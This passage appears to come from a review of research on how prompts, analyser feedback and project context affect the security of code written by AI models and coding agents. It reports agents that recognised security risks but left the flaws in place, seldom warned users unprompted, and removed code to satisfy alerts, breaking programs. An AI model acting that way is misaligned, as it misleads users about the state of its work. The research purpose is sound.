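The researchers compared these methods with two existing loops. FDSP gives the model a report from Bandit, asks for several possible fixes and tries each one. Self-Refine is the control, because the model criticises and revises its own code without an analyser. They also tested PromSec, which again broke many programs. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which is much larger.

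The researchers used security tests on one benchmark and real attacks on another, to avoid scoring the methods with the analysers that guided them. On the third, RiskyPy, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged whether each program worked and whether an attacker could exploit it. Two experts also labelled 50 of these programs for security. They agreed with each other on 66% of the programs, while GPT-5.1 agreed with one expert on 74% and the other on 72%, so it was about as consistent as the experts but far from exact.

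RiskyPy was the most favourable test for analyser feedback because it includes only tasks for which an analyser flagged a model's solution. The table gives the percentage of programs that worked and raised no alert, and the percentage that worked and were secure according to the judge.

| Model | Measure | No wrapper | Self-Refine | FDSP | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Working, no alert | 17.8 | 17.8 | 45.2 | 39.7 |
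| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Working and secure | 31.5 | 31.5 | 27.4 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Working, no alert | 19.2 | 18.7 | 47.0 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Working and secure | 34.7 | 25.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Working, no alert | 10.0 | 26.5 | 53.9 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Working and secure | 52.5 | 63.5 | 66.2 | 64.4 |

FDSP and Steering more than doubled the share of good programs for every model when the analysers judged the code. According to a separate judge, they helped only DeepSeek, and the Qwen models did slightly worse than with no wrapper. The researchers made 12 such comparisons on RiskyPy, covering Steering, Comment and two versions of FDSP on three models. The gain was significant in all 12 according to the analysers, but in only two according to the separate judge.

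Much of DeepSeek's improvement did not require an analyser. Self-Refine, the control, raised the model's secure-and-correct rate by 11.0 points, compared with 11.9 for Steering. Steering's main advantage was that it used only 1.7 times as many output tokens as a single attempt, while FDSP used 9.8 times as many and Self-Refine 18.3 times. But with Steering, Semgrep had to run after nearly every line, so a program took almost ten times as long to write.

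Self-Refine did not change the 14-billion-parameter model's secure-and-correct rate. It used hardly more tokens than a single attempt, so the model apparently generated little criticism of its own code. The study did not test a simple security reminder, so adding one sentence to the prompt might have achieved part of DeepSeek's gain.

On SecEvalPlus, no method made a significant improvement. The analysers missed about 95% of the insecure programs there, so even repairing every flagged program perfectly would have lowered DeepSeek's vulnerability rate by less than 3 percentage points.

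### Repairs that break the program

The Qwen models often removed the code that caused an alert and then failed to make the program work without it. The clearest case is `eval`, because a calculator that relies on it needs another way to interpret arithmetic. On tasks where Semgrep flagged `eval`, DeepSeek with Steering produced a secure, working program in 21 of 33 cases and broke none. With the same method, the larger Qwen model solved 2 of 63 and broke 23, and the smaller one solved none of 19 and broke 6.

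Steering worked better on simpler repairs. To fix one flaw in how code reads XML files, a model only has to replace the standard XML library with a safer one that works the same way. Steering solved 30 of 99 such cases for DeepSeek and broke 2. For the larger Qwen model, it solved 9 of 99 and broke 6.

These counts can understate the damage. If a program was already secure without the wrapper, the researchers classed the result as "did nothing", even if Steering stopped the program from working.

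The two Qwen models had similar results overall, despite a fivefold difference in size. On RiskyPy, Steering solved 1.5% of cases and broke 21.2% with the smaller Qwen model, solved 6.5% and broke 16.9% with the larger one, and solved 25.0% and broke 5.5% with DeepSeek. DeepSeek is larger than both, but also newer and from a different developer, so the experiment cannot show which difference made it better at repairs.

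Even the strongest model broke programs when an alert contradicted the task. The backends in BaxBench must listen on the address 0.0.0.0 so that they can be reached from outside their isolated environment. Semgrep flags this address because it can expose a private server to the internet. The prompt included an instruction to ignore any recommendation that conflicted with the task, but the models removed the required address in 79 of the 83 cases where the program had worked before. Two of the three models removed it every time.

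As a result, the share of DeepSeek's backends that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0% with Steering, and the share that were both secure and correct fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. FDSP left only 2.4% of its backends working. Successful attacks also became less common, because an attacker cannot reach a server that accepts no outside connections. Without functional tests, both wrappers would have appeared to improve security.

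The researchers recommend removing such alerts before the model sees them. A developer can do this for a known rule, such as the one about 0.0.0.0, but must know where the program will run. False alarms in general are a bigger problem for a wrapper than for a person, because developers tend to ignore alerts that seem wrong, while a model may change working code to satisfy them. On RiskyPy, the judge considered 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs secure.

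### Commercial coding products

Commercial coding products already include a wrapper in a broader sense, because the vendor surrounds the model with its own instructions and tools. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) measured how much this adds to the security of the code. Flood works for IOActive, a security consultancy with a commercial interest in drawing attention to insecure code. The test used 730 programming requests that did not mention security, covering 27 languages. IOActive's own static detectors gave each answer 2 points if it was secure, 1 if it was partly protected and 0 if it was vulnerable.

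| Product | Underlying model | Model alone | In the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9% | 63.4% |
| Codex App | GPT-5.4 | 59.5% | 78.7% |
| Codex App with a security skill | GPT-5.4 | 59.5% | 83.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not tested | 58.9% |

The percentages are shares of the available points. Codex App roughly halved the number of vulnerable answers, from 247 to 125, and adding a set of security instructions, the "security skill", reduced it to 90. Claude Code lowered the number from 288 to 229. With 730 requests, these differences are too large to be due to chance alone.

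The product affected scores more than the model did. All 23 models scored between 54.1% and 62.8% on their own, and some small open models did as well as large proprietary ones. CodeGemma, with 7 billion parameters, scored 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4. Testing GPT-5.4 alone would therefore have given a poor estimate of how secure Codex App's code was.

Flood's results do not show why the products did better. The products may run repair loops, include security instructions, or give the model more time and tools. Even a second attempt without any advice can help. When Flood ran 20 models five times at a high temperature, 13.8% of the tests received full points in one run and none in another. A product could therefore score higher by checking several attempts and keeping the best, even if the model itself were no better at secure coding.

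The scores also depend entirely on IOActive's detectors, which may work better on some products' coding styles than on others. Flood does not report whether the programs worked, so a product that wrote cautious but broken code could have scored well.

In a separate experiment, Flood tried six levels of security prompting on nine models. The second most detailed level gave examples of secure and insecure code, and the most detailed asked the model to review and fix its own output. Anthropic's models benefited from the request for self-review, but OpenAI's lost most of the improvement they had made at the level with examples. The local open models also did worse with self-review than at that level. Flood gives conflicting figures for the size of some of these effects, so only their direction is useful. The results suggest that self-review can fail to carry over from one large proprietary model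 to another, as well as from large models to small ones.

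## Security instructions for coding agents that work on whole projects

A security instruction may work differently for a coding agent than in a prompt for a single function, because the agent usually starts from an existing project. The existing code gives the agent both good and bad patterns to copy. The instruction is also only one of many texts the agent reads, along with the user's request, the vendor's hidden instructions, project files and error messages. An early choice, such as where to check passwords, also affects files that the agent writes much later.

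### What agents look for in a project

Agents read a lot of code but seldom search for anything related to security. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a study of how a project's existing code affects the security of generated code, reports that only 9% of agents' searches named a security concept, while 71% named something functional, such as a file format. The agents came across the safeguard relevant to their task in 27% to 36% of runs, and came across an insecure example, when the project contained one, in 43% to 51%. They wrote more working code than models given code by the best automatic selection method, but their secure-and-correct rate was almost the same.

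Developers can also give an agent standing instructions in a project file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) examines the effect of such files on 36 C and C++ tasks. The instructions in the study include writing code that compiles cleanly, passes all unit tests and is consistent with adjacent code. An agent that follows the last of these seemingly harmless instructions may copy an insecure pattern from the adjacent code.

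### Existing vulnerabilities as templates

In the 2021 Copilot study, neighbouring code affected security far more than a request for secure code did. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that existing code also strongly influences agents that use much newer models.

The experiment used 20 places in five real C and C++ projects where the original code had contained a memory flaw. At each place, the code was removed and an agent was asked to rewrite it from a short description. Each project had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere included the necessary safeguard. A result counted as secure if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the flaw no longer did so.

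One task, in the smart-card software OpenSC, was to build a file path by adding two bytes to an existing one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included a check that the new path would fit, but only when a similar function in another file had the same check. Over all 20 tasks, 91% of the model's results were secure with secure examples, compared with 42% with insecure ones.

All five models wrote less secure code when the examples were insecure. The table shows how the difference changed when one or two sentences were added to the prompt.

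| Added instruction | Difference between secure and insecure examples (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 |
| Avoid copying bugs, or a general security reminder | 11 to 32 |

The reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure results from 42% to 68% when the examples in the existing code were insecure, and from 91% to 100% when they were secure. It helped more with insecure examples, but almost a third of those results were still insecure.

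Sun and colleagues also had three of the models write 96 new web backends next to finished backends that the new ones did not depend on. The effect was weaker here, with insecure neighbours lowering the secure-and-correct rate by an average of 3.4 points and secure neighbours raising it by 4.4. Neighbours with flaws that could not occur in the new backend had little consistent effect, which suggests that the agents copied particular patterns and did not simply become less careful.

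Compared with an instruction to follow the existing style, warning the agents about bugs in existing code reduced both the harm from insecure neighbouring code and the benefit from secure neighbouring code. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, whether or not it was secure.

### SusVibes: features that once had a vulnerability

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested whether agents repeat mistakes that human programmers made in real projects. (Vibe coding means asking an agent for software and accepting the result with little review.) Their benchmark, SusVibes, turns past security fixes into feature requests:

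1. The researchers find a change that fixed a vulnerability and also changed the project's tests, then go back to the version just before it.
2. An agent deletes the vulnerable feature and some of the code around it. A second agent writes a request for the missing feature that does not mention security.
3. The agent under test builds the feature. Its solution has to pass the functional tests and the security tests that came with the original fix.

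They kept a task only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed version passed both. Five engineers then reviewed the security tests and revised those that might reject a secure solution for differing from the original fix. About 20,000 records of fixes yielded 186 tasks from 100 Python projects, which average 236,000 lines of code.

One task, from the website editor Wagtail, was to convert links into HTML. An agent's version worked for ordinary addresses but also accepted links that begin with `javascript:`, so a malicious author could run code in an administrator's browser. The human-written fix allows only safe types of address.

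Of the 12 combinations of agent program and model, SWE-agent, an open agent program, with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often. Its solutions worked for 57.0% of tasks but were both working and secure for only 11.8% of tasks. Across all 12 combinations, the rate of working and secure solutions ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%.

These prompts already contained a general security reminder, so the experiment doesn't show what a reminder adds. Zhao and colleagues tested two additions to it with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. In the first, the agent chose the likeliest weaknesses from a list before it began. The second was an oracle hint. Converted to numbers of tasks, the results were:

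| Security advice | Working (of 186) | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 106 | 22 | 21% |
| Reminder and the agent's own list | 93 | 27 | 29% |
| Reminder and oracle hint | 103 | 28 | 27% |

With its own list, the agent produced five additional secure solutions but 13 fewer working ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent paid so much attention to security that it missed functional requirements. The oracle hint reduced the number of working solutions by only three, but almost three-quarters of those that worked were vulnerable, even with the right answer in the prompt.

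Tasks that required changes to several files were harder. With only the reminder, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 87 of the 130 single-file tasks, 20 of them securely. It solved 19 of the 56 multi-file tasks, two of them securely. Its working solutions to multi-file tasks were also less often secure, but 19 solutions are too few to show that the larger edits caused this.

### Changing the agent, the model or the prompt

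Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, started from mistakes agents had made themselves. They audited 200 public web applications written almost entirely by AI and found 1,186 vulnerabilities, with at least one in 91% of the applications. More than half of the vulnerabilities broke a rule the user had not stated, such as the need to hash passwords before storing them.

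Other flaws resulted from the order in which the agent worked. In one application, it added an access check for a new group of web addresses but left 11 older ones open. In another, it wrote a login function with a note to add password verification later, and the application went online without that verification.

Deng and colleagues then restored 70 projects to their state before a vulnerability appeared and asked an agent to build the same feature again. The baseline set-up gave GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model, a short prompt in an agent program with default settings. Seven other set-ups each changed one thing from the baseline. All eight ran three times per task, for 1,680 runs in total.

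| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 25.7% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 26.2% |
| Security instructions added to the agent program | 25 | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for code "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
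| Detailed technical prompt | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code worked as well as adding security instructions, although the phrase does not mention security. Both cut the rate by more than half. These reductions exceed the margin of error even if the three runs of each task count as one independent result. Moving from the weakest model to the middle one also helped, but the strongest did no better than the middle one.

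The detailed technical prompt made the code much less secure. Deng and colleagues observed that the agent followed the specification more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. This does not necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that vague requests lead to more vulnerabilities, because a clear specification can still prescribe an unsafe way to build the program.

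The best fix depended on the cause of the flaw. For flaws caused by unstated security rules, the production prompt cut the rate of flaws from 24% to 6%, while asking for well-structured code or a review made no difference. The added security instructions did not help when the agent postponed a task and never finished it, though that result comes from only 21 runs.

A run counted as a success if the flaw did not return, even if the feature was broken or missing. Deng and colleagues tested the prompts and the added instructions only on GPT-5.6 Terra, so the effects on the weaker and stronger models are unknown.

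### When identical runs disagree

Deng and colleagues ran each of 70 tasks three times in each of eight set-ups, which gave 560 groups of three runs. In 123 groups, or 22%, the flaw returned in some runs but not in others. The runs in each group differed only in the random choices a model makes as it writes.

If every group had the same 26% chance of failure on each run, three runs would disagree 57% of the time. The actual rate was 22%, which implies that most tasks reliably succeed or reliably fail, while a minority are unpredictable.

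This matters for experiments that run each task once. When three runs disagree, two of the three pairs differ, so two runs with the same prompt would differ on about 15% of tasks. If SusVibes results varied as much, about 27 of its 186 tasks would change result on a second run. The net change could easily be five or six tasks, as large as the gains from the agent's own list and the oracle hint. SusVibes results may vary less because so few of its solutions are secure, but both gains remain uncertain.

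### Agents that recognise a risk and leave it in

Agents, like models writing a single function, sometimes fail to apply their security knowledge. Deng and colleagues found that the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk in 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned. In those runs, it often added a comment, warning or recommendation but left the insecure code in place.

SusVibes gives similar evidence. When the agent listed likely weaknesses before starting, it named about 56% of the target weaknesses in tasks where its solution worked but was insecure, and 67% in tasks where its solution was secure. Naming the right weakness may therefore help, but it is far from sufficient.

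Sun and colleagues questioned three of their agents about vulnerable code they had written. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in 70% of cases on average. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written it that way, they cited similar, equally vulnerable code elsewhere in the project in 77% of cases. These explanations are weak evidence of what caused the choice, but they are consistent with the results of the experiment that changed the surrounding code.

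The agents rarely warned of the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in its final message in 12% of vulnerable cases, Claude Opus 5 in 6%, and the other three models in none.

A separate review after the code is finished therefore looks promising, but Sun and colleagues did not measure how often the agents would report a flaw in secure code or whether they could repair the flaws they found. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, asking for a review in the original prompt prevented only four of 54 failures. A review may work better as a separate step, but the two experiments used different tasks and models. Deng and colleagues recommend that agent programs prevent an agent from finishing a task until it has dealt with any risk it has recognised.

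### An experiment on 400 new web applications

An agent that builds a new application has no insecure code to copy and can choose safe defaults from the start. For *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) wrote 100 specifications, from a page that greets a visitor by name to systems with several user roles. Two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5, built each application with and without a fixed paragraph of security requirements.

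The paragraph was the same for every application and much more specific than a reminder. It required parameterised queries, strong password hashing, secure cookies and several other protections. Andročec then ran the same static and dynamic scanners on all 400 applications.

| Measure | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
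| Findings per application, Codex CLI | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about outside packages | 198 | 344 |

After adjustment for the complexity and language of the applications, the paragraph of security instructions reduced findings by 35% with Claude Code (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%) and by 31% with Codex CLI. The two reductions did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This is direct evidence that the same instructions can help two large proprietary systems to a similar degree.

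The warnings about outside packages increased because the agents installed about twice as many packages. Some specifications had no user accounts, yet the agents often added login or session packages to meet the requirements. Three packages accounted for all the high-severity warnings that came only from newly added packages. Among the JavaScript applications that needed such packages, the 12 that used alternatives had no high-severity warnings, while the other 67 averaged five each. Naming suitable packages in the prompt might avoid most of these warnings, but Andročec did not test this.

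Each finding is a scanner report, and nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit it. Some findings concern a missing security header or a cookie setting, which may matter little in some applications. A package warning can concern code that the application never runs. After Andročec removed 832 likely false alarms, 6,721 findings remained, and only about a tenth of those were high severity.

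Most of the reduction was in headers, cookie settings and error messages that reveal too much. Scanners are less suited to finding broken access control, the most common type of vulnerability in Deng and colleagues' audit, because detecting it requires knowing what each user should be allowed to see. A 35% drop in findings therefore does not mean there are 35% fewer ways to attack an application.

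Of the 400 applications, 386 started, but Andročec did not report tests of their individual features. The experiment also had no control paragraph of the same length on another subject, so a longer, more demanding prompt could account for part of the effect.

### Effects of the task and effects of the model

Hints helped less on SusVibes than in most tests on smaller programs. With Claude Sonnet 4, the oracle hint lowered the insecure share of working solutions on SusVibes only from 79% to 73%, while guidance cut the same model's vulnerability rate by up to 45% in Ma and colleagues' study, so the choice of model doesn't obviously explain the difference. The two studies differed in both their tasks and how they judged security. Using an agent doesn't fully explain the weaker effect either, because security guidelines brought no significant overall improvement in *RealSec-bench*, where models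 wrote single functions for real Java projects.

Sun and colleagues' experiment shows the effect of the task most clearly, because they changed only the surrounding code and kept the model and the request the same. A test on isolated functions cannot detect this effect, so a reminder that works well in such a test may do less in a project full of insecure examples, or may seem unnecessary in one with good examples.

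Security instructions may also help more with new applications than with existing ones. Andročec suggests that this is because the agent is still choosing the defaults. The contrast with SusVibes would fit this explanation, but the SusVibes results come from older models and from tests of specific flaws, and those differences could also explain the contrast.

Some differences clearly come from the model. On identical tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated old flaws much more often than GPT-5.6 Terra. In the C and C++ projects, instructions about using existing code had less effect on the open model GLM 5.3 than on the proprietary models. But GLM 5.3 is a frontier model, and none of these four experiments included a small open model.
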